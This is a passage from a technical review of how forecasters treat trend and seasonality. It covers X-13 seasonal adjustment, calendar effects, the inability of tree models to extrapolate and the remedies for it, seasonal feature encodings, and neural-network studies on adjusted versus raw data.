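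In the second step, the program removes the outlier and calendar effects and extends the series with forecasts, by two years or more in the labour-force case, because the next step uses averages centred on each date. In quarterly data, a simple centred average gives a weight of 1/4 to the quarter itself and to each of its two neighbours, and 1/8 to each of the two quarters beyond them. For quarter 37 of the example, this average is 174, which equals the trend, and subtracting it from 178 gives the seasonal effect of +4. The average for quarter 40 needs quarters 41 and 42, which are not yet available, so the program uses forecasts for them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *X-13ARIMA-SEATS Reference Manual* (2017) calls this extension a fundamentally important use of the model.

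The third step uses either X-11 or SEATS. X-11 works by repeated approximation, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Seasonal Adjustment Questions and Answers*. It removes a rough trend, then averages what remains for each month across neighbouring years to get rough seasonal factors. It removes those factors to get a better trend, then refines the factors, replacing extreme values along the way. SEATS also uses moving averages, but derives their weights from the model fitted in the first step, whereas X-11 selects from a fixed set.

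Both methods let the seasonal pattern change smoothly. Under the standard X-11 options, the final estimate of a month's seasonal factor uses six to ten years of data centred on that month, so agencies revise recent factors as later data arrive. In the last step, statisticians check that the series is seasonal, that they can estimate the pattern reliably, and that none of it remains in the adjusted figures.

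X-13 can adjust a series in multiplicative or additive mode. In the Census Bureau's examples, a January value of 100,000 with a multiplicative factor of 0.80 becomes 125,000, and a value of 90,000 with an additive factor of −10,000 becomes 100,000. Multiplying the adjusted forecast by the projected factor, or adding the factor in additive mode, returns the forecast to original units. If next January's adjusted forecast is 130,000 and the projected multiplicative factor is still 0.80, the forecast in original units is 104,000.

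The choice between additive and multiplicative adjustment matters most when the level jumps. Suppose the underlying level of unemployment is 100 and the seasonal effect adds 10, a factor of 1.10. If a shock lifts the underlying level to 300 while the seasonal effect stays at 10, dividing the observed 310 by 1.10 gives 282, which is 18 too low. For this reason, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began switching household series from multiplicative to additive factors in April 2020, as pandemic outliers appeared, and by the end of that year nearly all the directly adjusted series were additive. It later restored multiplicative factors for series whose diagnostics showed a strong need for them.

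### Calendar effects

Some calendar effects do not repeat on the same dates every year, so a fixed monthly pattern misses them. A building-permit office that closes at weekends issues more permits in a month with more weekdays. Statisticians call this a trading-day effect and estimate it by regression on how often each day of the week occurs in the month. A leap-year February also has 3.6 per cent more days than an ordinary one. When the Census Bureau multiplicatively adjusts a series that accumulates over the month, such as sales, it rescales each February to the average length of 28.25 days.

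Moving holidays shift activity between months. If Easter affects sales equally on each of the eight days before it and falls on 4 April, five eighths of the effect belongs to March and three eighths to April. Suppose the whole effect is 8 units and, the year before, all of it fell in April. Seasonal differencing would then show a rise of 5 in March and a fall of 5 in April, although only the date of Easter had changed. In X-13, the forecaster can enter the share of the affected days that falls in each month as a regression variable.

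The monthly US payroll survey has a calendar effect because the gap between surveys can be either four or five weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Seasonal Adjustment Technical Notes* list adjustments for this effect and for Easter, Labor Day and election poll workers. The Bureau estimates the effect with eleven variables, one for each month except March, since the gap between the February and March surveys is almost always four weeks. Adjusting payrolls with STL or monthly indicators does not automatically make any of these corrections.

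### Large swings and residual seasonality

Seasonal swings in economic data can exceed the effect of a recession. Saad and Walker cite a 2013 finding by the economist Jonathan Wright that, for US payroll employment, the average gap between adjusted and unadjusted monthly changes is much larger than the usual monthly variation in the adjusted data. Small errors in the seasonal factors can therefore look like real changes in the economy. With employment near 155 million, a 0.1 per cent error in the seasonal factor moves the adjusted level by about 155,000 jobs.

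Official adjustment can also leave some seasonality in the data, which statisticians call residual seasonality. Economists noticed in 2015 that published US GDP growth was systematically weak in first quarters, and later work attributed this to residual seasonality. Research published in 2025 found a similar pattern in five measures of consumer-price inflation. One reason may be that agencies adjust many series separately and then add them up, so small remnants in the components can accumulate in the total. The Census Bureau sometimes repeats its tests on quarterly versions of monthly series that feed into GDP to guard against a related problem.

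Saad and Walker measured the seasonality left in eight US monthly series after adjustment with X-13. Variation at seasonal frequencies in the adjusted data was between 0.3 and 4.6 per cent of that in the unadjusted data, so the remaining seasonality was small in these series. A forecaster using adjusted data can still easily check for it by regressing changes in the adjusted training series on month or quarter indicators.

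### Adjusted or unadjusted data

Forecasters who want to predict the published adjusted figure have good reason to train on adjusted data. If they forecast the unadjusted figure instead, they must also forecast the agency's seasonal factor to convert it. Agencies also correct for holidays and survey timing more carefully than most forecasters can, and a short series may cover too few years to estimate twelve monthly effects.

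The case for adjusting inside the model is stronger when the user needs the unadjusted figure, as a retailer planning stock does. The model can learn seasonality and its other relationships together, and it does not depend on an agency's choices. *Structural Periodic Vector Autoregressions* warns that prior adjustment may distort useful information, and cites 2021 work showing that the results of some macroeconomic models depend heavily on the adjustment method. Agencies also revise past adjusted values when they update their seasonal factors. With the January figures, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) recalculated adjusted consumer prices for the previous five years.

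Whether to remove seasonality before training a neural network may depend on how similar the series are. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019) conclude in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* that a network trained on many series can model seasonality directly when the series have similar seasonal patterns. They recommend removing seasonality first when the patterns differ.

Saad and Walker compared a flexible model of unadjusted data with X-13's own forecasts. Their program searches over combinations of trend and periodic components and averages the plausible ones. They forecast the eight US series up to twelve months ahead from December origins between 2000 and 2023. The program's root mean squared error was lower than X-13's for six series, by 21 per cent for housing starts, 15 per cent for core consumer prices and 2 to 7 per cent for the other four. Most of the individual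 differences were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Since X-13 also forecast the unadjusted data, the study compares two ways of modelling seasonality and does not test training on officially adjusted data.

Their simulations are more informative about when to impose a seasonal pattern and when to let the model find one. The simulations used monthly series with a known seasonal component, modelled on airline passenger numbers, and tested how well each program predicted that component. With 36 months of data, neither program was clearly better. With 72 months, X-13, which imposes a seasonal pattern, was significantly more accurate at ten of the twelve horizons, but with 144 months the flexible program was significantly more accurate at ten. Even with 72 months, the flexible program forecast the series itself at least as well as X-13 at almost every horizon, so a better estimate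 of the seasonal component did not guarantee a better forecast.

### Removing or keeping seasonality in US payrolls

Bhatia (2020), in *Predicting Nonfarm Employment*, tried both approaches with a tree model to predict total US nonfarm payroll employment before its official release, using records from five large payroll providers, storm data and weekly unemployment claims. The target was the revised official figure, not the first release that markets react to. Bhatia removed the trend by taking first differences, which Bhatia found worked better than other methods.

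In one version, Bhatia then took 12-month differences of both the inputs and the target. Undoing the two steps gives an employment forecast equal to last month's employment, plus the change in the same month a year earlier, plus the model's output. The other version kept the seasonality and gave the model twelve yes/no columns indicating the month. Both used extremely randomised trees, which average the predictions of many decision trees with randomly chosen split points. Bhatia tested them on data from January 2012 to March 2020, adding each tested period to the training data before the next forecast.

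| Version | R-squared | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonality removed by 12-month differences | 0.998509 | 0.9694 |
| Seasonality kept, with month columns | 0.99846 | 0.9899 |

Directional accuracy is the share of months in which the forecast moves the same way as the actual figure. The abstract gives it as 99.99 per cent, but the body of the paper gives 98.99 per cent.

These results do not show which version is better. The R-squared values differ by 0.00005, and over 99 months one version got the direction wrong about three times and the other about once. Direction is also easy to predict in unadjusted payrolls because they normally fall in January and July. Bhatia did not report a benchmark that repeats the previous year's change for the same month, so the paper does not show how much the trees added. Both versions missed badly in March 2020. Bhatia attributed this to the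 payroll providers counting everyone active at any time in the month, while the official survey counted only people paid for the period that included the 12th.

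## Trend and seasonality in tree models

Bhatia differenced payroll employment before training trees on it, and in one version added a column for each month. Differencing was nearly necessary because a tree cannot forecast a value outside the range of its training targets. Month columns are one of several ways to supply the season as a feature, and there is little evidence for preferring any one of them.

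### Why trees cannot extrapolate

A regression tree sorts the training examples into groups with yes/no questions about the features, such as whether the previous value was above 150. To choose a question, the algorithm tries the possible thresholds on every feature and keeps the one that most reduces the squared gaps between the targets and their group averages. It then repeats the search inside each group until a stopping rule ends it. The final groups are the leaves. The forecast for a new input $x$ is the average target in $L(x)$, the leaf where that input lands:

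$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{|L(x)|}\sum_{i \in L(x)} y_i$$

A regression tree forecasts an average of training values, so its forecast cannot exceed the largest of them. In the example series, the largest value in the 40 training quarters is 182, but seven of the eight test values are higher. Even if a tree made the best possible forecasts under this limit, 178 for quarter 42 and 182 for the other seven quarters, its mean absolute error would be 7.5, a MASE of 1.24.

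Adding the date as a feature does not let a tree extend the trend beyond the training period. A single split halfway through that period gives an average of 121 for the first 20 quarters and 161 for the last 20, and all later dates fall in the second group. More splits can shrink the last group to quarters 37 to 40, which average 177, but the forecast is then 177 for every future quarter.

A random forest trains many trees, each on a random resample of the examples, and averages their forecasts. The resampling slightly lowers the highest possible forecast. Using four lags leaves 36 training examples, and about 36 per cent of the resamples omit quarter 40. Trees grown on those resamples cannot forecast more than 178, so the forest cannot forecast more than about 180.5, even if every tree puts its largest target in a leaf of its own.

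Gradient boosting adds trees up instead of averaging them. It starts from the average training target $\bar y$, fits a small tree $h_1$ to the errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the forecast, and repeats the process $M$ times:

$$F_M(x) = \bar y + \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(x)$$

The fraction $\eta$, the learning rate, is often 0.1. Suppose each tree makes only the halfway split on the example series. The forecast starts at 141, and the errors in the second half of the training period average 20, so the first tree raises the forecast there to 143. The second raises it to 144.8, and later trees bring it ever closer to 161, the average that a single tree would forecast.

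A model that sums trees can forecast values above the largest training target. Suppose that sales rise by 10 in December and by 10 during promotions, and that the training data contain no December promotion. One tree can add 10 for the month and another can add 10 for the promotion, so the forecast for a December promotion may exceed every training target. Summing trees does not usually let the model extend a trend, because each tree treats a date or lag beyond the training range the same as the most extreme one in the training data.

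Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, checked how closely boosted trees keep to the ceiling in practice. They trained one model on many individual series, such as the spending of separate business customers, and then asked it to forecast the total of them all, a number far above anything in training. In 48 fits on simulated data, no forecast exceeded the largest training target, and the highest reached 95 per cent of it. If the actual value is $g$ times the largest training target, a forecast at or below the ceiling must miss by a share of at least

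$$1 - \frac{1}{g}$$

In the example series, the last test value of 198 is 1.09 times the training maximum, so the forecast for that quarter must be at least 8 per cent too low. Measured errors were larger than the minimum because most leaves average several targets and so predict less than the training maximum. At $g = 1.15$, the minimum is 13 per cent and the average error was 34 per cent. At $g = 2$, the minimum is 50 per cent and the average error was 59 per cent.

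Those gaps came from adding series together, not from growth over time, so the 34 per cent does not show how far a tree will miss on a slowly growing economic series. In one experiment, Islam and Mohammed used a simulated panel that grew by about 7 per cent a year. When they added the total, with extra weight, to the training data, the error one month ahead fell from 93 to 15 per cent. They attribute the remaining error to the same ceiling, because a growing total keeps rising above its highest training value. The error rose to 61 per cent when each forecast became an input to the next.

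### Ways around the ceiling

Differencing is the most familiar remedy. The tree forecasts changes, which stay between −8 and +8 in the example series, and the forecaster adds them to the last known level.

A tree trained on changes rather than levels still cannot predict a change larger than the largest in its training data. Take a series that starts at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a quarter. By quarter 40 it stands at 220.8, and its latest change, the largest so far, is 4.3. The tree can add at most 4.3 a quarter, so its forecast for quarter 48 cannot exceed 255.4, against an actual value of 258.7. The shortfall is 1.3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a tree trained on levels. Differencing the logarithm removes the shortfall, because the growth rate is constant.

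The same limit probably explains a result in the study of totals. Islam and Mohammed found that seasonal differencing prevented the collapse, and they describe the annual change as scale-free. A growth rate is scale-free, but the annual change of a total in dollars is far larger than that of any single customer, so the trees could forecast only a small part of it. On the simulated panel growing by about 7 per cent a year, the error after seasonal differencing was 6.9 per cent, compared with about 6.5 per cent for repeating last year's value. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from adding last year's value back rather than from the trees.

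### Subtracting the mean of the input window

Another remedy is to measure each target from the recent level of the series. The forecaster takes the $p$ lags that serve as features, computes their mean, and subtracts it from the target and usually from the lags as well:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} y_{t-j}, \qquad y^*_t = y_t - w_t, \qquad \hat y_t = w_t + \hat y^*_t$$

The window contains only observations from before the target date, so subtracting its mean uses no later data. With four lags in the example series, the window for quarter 41 holds 178, 170, 178 and 182, with a mean of 177. The seasonal effects cancel over a full year, so the mean equals the trend two and a half quarters before the target date. The trend rises by 5 over that time, so the transformed target is 5 plus the seasonal effect, which gives +9, −1, +5 and +7 for the four quarters. A tree with four leaves can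 learn these numbers exactly. Its forecast for quarter 41 is 177 + 9 = 186, and feeding each forecast back into the window gives the correct values for the other seven test quarters.

The method is a compromise between a fitted line and first differences. Suppose the strike cuts the value for quarter 40 from 182 to 177. The window mean falls by 1.25, so the forecast for quarter 41 is 184.75 if the tree still puts the altered lags in the first-quarter leaf. The fitted line gives about 186, and first differences give 181. If the lower level is permanent, the window mean fully reflects it after a year.

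Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, tested these remedies on the 23,000 yearly series of the M4 forecasting competition, whose data came mostly from business, economic, financial and demographic records. They forecast six years ahead with lags 1 to 5 as features. Test values went outside the historical range in about 76 per cent of the series. For comparison they ran two standard statistical methods. ARIMA differences a series if necessary and models it from its own past values and errors, and exponential smoothing gives recent observations more weight than old ones.

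| Model | Treatment of the trend | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | None | 7.902 | 6.579 |
| Single tree | Target and lags divided by window mean | 4.563 | 3.301 |
| Single tree | Differences, where a test called for them | 4.020 | 2.667 |
| Single tree | Window mean subtracted from target only | 3.528 | 2.551 |
| Single tree | Window mean subtracted from target and lags | 3.387 | 2.468 |
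| Random forest | Window mean subtracted from target and lags | 3.170 | 2.277 |
| ARIMA | Built in | 3.401 | 2.314 |
| Exponential smoothing | Built in | 3.444 | 2.329 |

All the scores are well above 1 because MASE divides by the error of one-year-ahead forecasts, which are easier than forecasts up to six years ahead. Subtracting the window mean cut the single tree's mean score by 57 per cent, which is strong evidence that a tree fails on untreated trending data.

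The evidence that subtracting window means works better than differencing is weaker. Martínez and Frías subtracted the window mean in every series, but differenced only those that a statistical test judged non-stationary. Where the test missed a trend, the tree still could not forecast beyond the range of its training values. The score of 4.020 therefore reflects both differencing and the test's mistakes. The gap between the two methods is also much smaller in the medians, 2.667 against 2.468, which suggests that a minority of badly handled series caused much of the gap in the averages.

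The single tree's apparent lead over ARIMA is only 0.4 per cent in the mean, and its median is worse. The random forest's lead is more solid, at 7 per cent in the mean and 2 per cent in the median. Martínez and Frías compared the transformations on the same test data they used for the final ranking, which slightly favours the winner, but with 23,000 series the effect is probably tiny.

### Linear terms inside and outside the trees

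A forecaster can also let a linear model handle the trend. One way is to fit the linear model first, train trees on its errors, and add the two forecasts. The linear model can extrapolate, so the ceiling on tree predictions limits only the trees' correction.

Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, objects that a linear model fitted first and at full strength captures as much of the signal as it can before the trees start. LGB+, an extension of the gradient-boosting library LightGBM, instead mixes the two during boosting. At each step, it fits a small tree and a regression on a single predictor, then keeps whichever does better on observations left out of that step.

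The test covered six US quarterly series, including output, unemployment and inflation, from 2007 to 2019. One quarter ahead, LGB+ had a root mean squared error for unemployment 0.67 times that of a four-lag autoregression, compared with 0.86 for both plain LightGBM and a random forest. LGB+ beat plain LightGBM on four of the six series at that horizon and tied on the other two. Four quarters ahead, plain LightGBM had the lower error on all six, so the paper's claim that the hybrid consistently does better holds only at short horizons. After the pandemic, both methods forecast unemployment one quarter ahead worse than the autoregression, with errors 1.39 and 1.51 times as large.

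These gains reflect the difficulty trees have with a sloping line, which they can only approximate with flat steps. The gains have little to do with extrapolating a trend, because Goulet Coulombe had already transformed the predictors to make them stationary. To stay within 1 per cent of a line's total rise, a tree needs 50 equal steps, which leaves about five observations per step when roughly 250 quarterly observations are available for training. A regression needs only an intercept and a slope. The study did not include the two-step method in its comparison, so it does not show how much accuracy the mixing adds.

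*Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (März and Rasul, 2024) raises practical objections to removing trend and seasonality with a separate model for each series. Maintaining many such models is laborious, the approach works less well for series without a clear trend, and separate models cannot learn from one another. These objections matter much more to a retailer forecasting thousands of products than to someone forecasting a few national aggregates.

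LightGBM can split the data in the usual way but fit a linear regression in each leaf instead of taking an average. In the example series, a leaf that regresses the target on lag 4 recovers the rule that each value is 8 more than the value a year earlier, so it forecasts 186 for quarter 41. However, a leaf may hold few observations, and an error in its slope matters more the further the forecast is from those observations. Islam and Mohammed found that this option reduced the shortfall only partly and inconsistently.

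März and Rasul propose trees that keep constant leaves but output the coefficients of a standard time-series model, which then makes the forecast. In the example series, an autoregression with coefficients of 1, 1 and −1 on lags 1, 4 and 5 is exact, since 182 + 178 − 174 = 186. Those coefficients never change, so trees can represent them easily, yet the forecast lies above every training value.

### Month numbers, month columns and Fourier terms

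Seasonality does not run into the ceiling in the same way, because next December resembles past Decembers once the trend is gone. The forecaster only has to supply features from which the tree can work out the season. A monthly series allows two main encodings. Calendar indicators name the month, either as a number $m_t$ from 1 to 12 or as twelve yes/no columns, the monthly version of the quarter indicators in the seasonal regression. Replacing one column of categories with a yes/no column for each is one-hot encoding. Fourier terms are pairs of sine and cosine values that trace the yearly cycle:

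$$\sin\left(\frac{2\pi k\, m_t}{12}\right), \quad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\, m_t}{12}\right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

functime's *Seasonality*, part of the documentation of a Python forecasting library, offers a single categorical column, the twelve columns, and Fourier terms. With $K = 3$ the Fourier terms take up six columns.

The pair with $k = 1$ arranges the months in a circle, like the hours on a clock. December is at the top, with a cosine of 1 and a sine of 0, and March is a quarter-turn clockwise, with a sine of 1 and a cosine of 0. The usual argument for Fourier terms is that they make December and January neighbours, whereas the month numbers 12 and 1 are as far apart as possible.

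That argument matters a great deal for a linear regression. With only the month number, it can fit just a straight line from January to December. One sine-cosine pair lets it fit a single smooth wave, and further pairs add detail. With $K = 6$ pairs, the last sine is always zero, which leaves 11 useful columns. Together with a constant, they can fit any monthly pattern exactly, as twelve month columns would.

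A tree uses its features differently, because each split only tests whether a value is above or below a threshold. Given the month number, a tree can isolate December with one split, at 11.5, and February with two, at 1.5 and 2.5. With one sine–cosine pair, December again takes one split, because its cosine is 1 and the next highest, in November and January, is 0.87. March also takes one split, on the sine. February again takes two, since a sine above 0.7 leaves February, March and April, and a cosine above 0.25 then leaves only February.

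The sine and cosine pair has an advantage for groups of months that straddle the new year. A cosine above 0.7 selects November, December and January with one split. A month number needs two splits, which put January in a different leaf from November and December. For January to March, the month number needs one split and the pair needs two. The table gives the smallest number of splits that separates each group from the other months.

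| Months to separate | Month number | Twelve yes/no columns | One sine–cosine pair | Native categorical split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| January | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| February | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| March | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| November to January | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| January to March | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| March, June, September and December | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If each month has its own yes/no column, a tree can isolate any single month with one split. Isolating a group of months takes one split per month and puts each month in a separate leaf. With 20 years of monthly data, each of those leaves holds at most 20 observations, so a pattern shared by three winter months is harder to estimate than if they shared a leaf.

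Native categorical splits avoid both problems. Some libraries, including LightGBM, can treat the month as an unordered category and split the twelve months into any two groups. There are 2,047 such splits, but for squared error the algorithm can sort the months by their average target and test only the 11 splits that preserve that order, since the best split is always among them. In short series, this flexibility can lead the algorithm to fit noise, such as by grouping March, July and October because all three happened to be strong in the few years available.

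A pattern that takes two splits to isolate is harder for a tree to learn than the number of splits suggests, because the algorithm chooses each split for its immediate gain. Suppose only February is unusual. A direct split on February removes all the variation between months. The best first split on the month number groups January with February and removes 45 per cent of that variation. The best first split on the sine–cosine pair groups February with March and April and removes 27 per cent. If a lag offers a larger immediate gain, the tree splits on the lag first, and in a small sample it may run out of observations before it splits on the month.

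Random forests also make the sine and cosine pair harder to use, because they usually consider only a random selection of features at each split. The sine alone cannot separate February from April, since both have a sine of 0.87, so the tree can tell them apart only if a later split considers the cosine.

Higher harmonics, the pairs with $k$ above 1, give a tree no new information, because one pair already gives each month a distinct position, but they make some groups of months easier to isolate. The cosine with $k = 2$ peaks in June and December. The cosine with $k = 4$ equals 1 in March, June, September and December and −0.5 in all other months, so one split isolates the last month of every quarter, which is useful if firms book sales before closing their quarterly accounts. In quarterly data, a tree can isolate any quarter with one split on the sine or cosine of a single pair.

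Neither encoding works well when the seasonal pattern grows over time. If the December peak rises from 10 to 20 units over the training period, a December leaf averages the peaks and forecasts about 15. Taking logarithms first fixes this when the peak is a stable percentage of the level.

### The seasonal lag

The seasonal lag (lag 12 in monthly data, lag 4 in quarterly data) is a third way to give a tree model seasonal information. Like seasonal differencing, it reflects the latest year, including any one-off disturbances, whereas a tree with calendar features averages over past years. If given both, the tree can use the lag in some months and the calendar features in others.

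Martínez and Frías give an artificial quarterly series in which the first three quarters of every year are 5 and the fourth is 10. Lag 1 is 5 for the second, third and fourth quarters, so a tree with only that feature forecasts their average, 6.7, for all three. Lag 2 or lag 3 alone fails in the same way, while lag 4 makes the forecast exact. The first three lags together would also work, since only a fourth quarter follows three 5s.

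The three-lag solution suggests that the gain from the seasonal lag depends on which other lags the tree already has. The results on the 24,000 quarterly M4 series fit that. In that test, a single tree forecast eight quarters ahead after the window mean was subtracted.

| Lags used by the single tree | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.582 | 1.165 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.470 | 1.110 |
| 1 to 3 | 1.397 | 1.079 |
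| 1 to 4 | 1.344 | 1.032 |

Adding lag 2 cut the mean score by 7 per cent, adding lag 3 by 5 per cent and adding lag 4 by 4 per cent. The experiment does not isolate the value of lag 4, because each added lag also lengthens the window whose mean is subtracted. The window must have four lags to cover a whole year and have a mean free of seasonality.

The random forest's lead on the yearly series did not carry over to the quarterly ones, where a forest with all four lags scored 1.203, compared with 1.165 for ARIMA and 1.161 for exponential smoothing. Martínez and Frías did not try month or quarter indicators or Fourier terms, so their results do not show whether calendar features would have closed the gap. The yearly and quarterly scores are not comparable because they come from different series, and the yearly forecasts reach six years ahead while the quarterly ones reach two.

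Seasonal lags work less well in weekly data, such as unemployment claims. Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Strong Baseline for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* that a year lasts about 52.18 weeks, so no whole number of weeks reaches back exactly one year. A public holiday in week 47 of one year may fall in week 48 of another. Weekly indicators are also harder to estimate, because ten years of data leave only about ten observations for each of the 52 columns. Fourier terms can use a cycle length of 52.18 weeks, and a few pairs can describe a smooth yearly pattern. The case for Fourier terms is much stronger for weekly data than for monthly data, though the studies that Godahewa and colleagues cite for it mostly use models other than trees.

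### How well the evidence supports Fourier terms

Little evidence supports using Fourier terms instead of month numbers in tree models, although guides to machine-learning forecasting commonly advise it. An example in the scikit-learn documentation predicts hourly bicycle rentals from features that include the hour, weekday and month as plain numbers. Boosted trees had an average error of 4.4 per cent of peak demand, compared with 14.2 per cent for a linear regression on the same columns. According to the documentation, trees can learn a rising and falling pattern from a plain number, whereas a linear model cannot. The result supports keeping plain numbers for trees, but both models used the same encoding, so it does not show whether Fourier terms would make trees more or less accurate.

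Ghosh and Maiti (2026), in *Modelling and Forecasting of Complex Multiple Seasonalities in Categorical Time Series*, compared two encodings of seasonality, seasonal indicators and Fourier terms, within the same models. Each model used the current air-quality category in Kolkata and one of the two encodings to forecast the next day's category, with training data from 2019 to 2023 and test data from 2024. The models were a random forest; a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between categories; an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time; and an ordinal logistic regression, a linear model for ranked categories.

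| Model | Accuracy with indicators | Accuracy with Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 71.31% | 65.85% |
| Support vector machine | 72.68% | 73.50% |
| LSTM | 72.88% | 73.70% |
| Ordinal logistic regression | 72.95% | 74.04% |

The forest predicted about 20 fewer of the 366 days correctly after the switch to Fourier terms. The other three models each predicted three to four more correctly, too few to count as a reliable difference. This pattern fits the argument about splits, since Fourier terms suit trees less well than they suit models that add weighted features together.

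The forest result is a limited test of encodings because the two sets of features carried different information. The indicators marked the broad season, the weekend and the weeks around the Diwali festival, but not the month. A fixed yearly wave cannot locate Diwali, which moves from year to year. Two simple models that used only the current category reached 72.68 per cent, more than the forest achieved with either encoding. The seasonal features may have made the forest's forecasts worse, whichever way Ghosh and Maiti encoded them.

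Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of encodings, in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, but they used pretrained forecasting models rather than trees. They tested seven encodings of the hour, weekday and public holidays on four such models, which forecast a new series without further training, using nine datasets of hourly energy, transport, traffic and water use. No encoding was best for every model. Among the three conventional encodings, sine–cosine pairs had the lowest average error for three models, by about 1 per cent or less, and plain numbers had the lowest for the fourth.

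For three of the four models, a less common encoding did better than all three conventional ones. It replaces each combination of hour and weekday with the average value for that combination in the data before the forecast. A monthly equivalent would replace "December" with the average December remainder so far. A tree could use this column well because the column puts months with similar levels next to each other, as native categorical splits do when they sort months by average target.

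The choice of encoding mattered much more on public holidays, when the worst encoding had an error 44 to 83 per cent higher than the best for the same model, compared with 5 to 10 per cent higher on ordinary days. Much of the holiday gap came from how the encodings represented the holiday itself. For monthly economic series, adding an Easter variable may therefore be worth more effort than choosing between month columns and sine–cosine pairs.

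None of these three comparisons uses economic data, and only the air-quality study tries both encodings in a tree. The M4 experiments use trees on business and economic series, but they compare only lags. A forecaster with a monthly economic series therefore has no direct evidence for choosing an encoding, but can fit the same model with each one and compare the errors on the validation period. A reasonable starting point is the month as a number or a native category, together with lag 12, since both add little computation and the tree need not split on either.

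## Whether removing trend and seasonality first improves forecasts

A single decision tree cannot extrapolate a trend on its own. Martínez and Frías cut its average error on yearly series by more than half by subtracting the mean of the input window. Many other models can extrapolate to some extent, and researchers have disagreed since the early 1990s about whether these models forecast better from raw or adjusted data.

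### Remove, leave in or test

The main argument for removing both trend and seasonality is that economic series are short. Ten years of monthly data give only 108 training examples if the inputs are the previous 12 months. A neural network passes its inputs through hidden units, each of which takes a weighted sum and applies a fixed curve to it. With 12 inputs and six hidden units, the network has 85 weights to estimate from those 108 examples. If adjusting the data lets it use only the previous two months, it has 25. Adjustment also helps when a series is growing. Hewamalage and colleagues note in their study of recurrent networks that the usual curves flatten out for large inputs, so a network trained on a rising series can have trouble forecasting values above its training range, though the limit is less strict than for a tree.

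Forecasters who leave trend and seasonality in the data argue that removing them can discard signal. Differencing a trend-stationary series, for example, loses the position of the trend line. Errors in the estimated trend or seasonal component also carry over into the data used to train the model. Removal can also separate related effects. If Christmas sales rise more in years of strong income growth, a fixed December effect is wrong in most years, whereas a model of the original series can link the December rise to income growth directly.

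The remaining option is to try several treatments on a validation period and keep the one with the lowest error. The best treatment depends on the series, the model and the horizon, but a unit-root test uses only the series. If the validation period is short, however, a treatment can have the lowest error by luck.

### Seasonality in neural networks

Early results encouraged forecasters to leave seasonality in. Patil (1990), in *Neural Networks as Forecasting Experts*, compared neural networks with ARIMA, a statistical method, on 111 series from the M-competition, a 1982 forecasting contest. The networks for monthly series took the previous 12 or 24 months as inputs, which covered at least one full seasonal cycle, and forecast about as well as ARIMA. Sharda and Patil found the same in 1992 on 75 of the series. But a network that matches ARIMA may still be less accurate than it would have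 been with adjusted data.

*Time series forecasting using neural networks* (1999), by Nelson and colleagues, compared networks trained on seasonally adjusted data with networks trained on unadjusted data, using the same 68 monthly series from the M-competition. On the seasonal series, the networks trained on adjusted data were significantly more accurate. Zhang and Qi (2005) then tested trend and seasonality together on simulated and real series. They found that networks handled neither well in raw data. Removing either one reduced errors sharply, and removing both worked best.

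Kourentzes and Crone (2010), in *Modelling Deterministic Seasonality with Artificial Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, recount Curry's 2007 objection that a network needs enough lags to cover the seasonal cycle, and that Zhang and Qi's result might partly reflect a poor choice of lags. Another 2007 study found that networks could learn monthly patterns when given enough lags, while a third study, on quarterly data, again found that adjustment helped.

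Kourentzes and Crone distinguished seasonal patterns that stay fixed from ones that drift, which earlier studies had not done. They simulated eight monthly series with fixed patterns and compared several ways of giving networks the seasonal information. Seasonal differencing usually performed worst. For one of the two simulated patterns at the highest noise level, its average validation error was 1.41 times that of the best method. This is about the square root of 2, the ratio expected when seasonal differencing doubles the squared error.

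They then ran the same comparison on 60 monthly transport series, chosen because statistical tests indicated a fixed seasonal pattern. They measured error with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which expresses each error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual value.

| How the network handled seasonality | Test sMAPE |
|---|---|
| Average level of each month, as one input | 16.70% |
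| Twelve yes/no columns | 16.85% |
| One sine–cosine pair | 17.53% |
| Month number | 17.85% |
| Lag 12, without calendar inputs | 20.10% |
| Seasonal differencing | 20.69% |

Exponential smoothing scored 17.64 per cent, so the choice of seasonal treatment decided whether the network beat a standard method.

This is good evidence against seasonal differencing when the pattern is fixed, but weaker evidence against seasonal adjustment in general. Kourentzes and Crone did not try subtracting a fixed effect for each month, the removal method suited to such series. Their best method also starts by estimating the monthly effects, but uses them as an input instead of subtracting them.

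### Trends in neural networks

After their 2005 study, Min Qi and G. Peter Zhang examined trends alone in *Trend Time–Series Modeling and Forecasting With Neural Networks* (2008). They simulated 100 series of 250 observations from each of eight processes, using 200 observations of each series for training, 25 for validation and 25 for testing. The networks received the raw series, a time index alone, the series minus a fitted line, or its first differences. For every strategy except the time index, Qi and Zhang used the validation period to choose among 25 networks, which combined one to five lags with one to five hidden units.

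| Simulated series | Most accurate strategy |
|---|---|
| Straight trend line | Subtracting a line, significantly better than differencing |
| Random walk with drift | Differencing |
| Near unit root (0.99 and 0.97) | Differencing, by a small margin |
| Curved trend line | Differencing, significantly better than the other three |
| Curved stochastic trend | Differencing |
| Trend line with a break | Subtracting a line, with differencing close behind |
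| Stochastic trend with a break | Differencing, with subtracting a line close behind |

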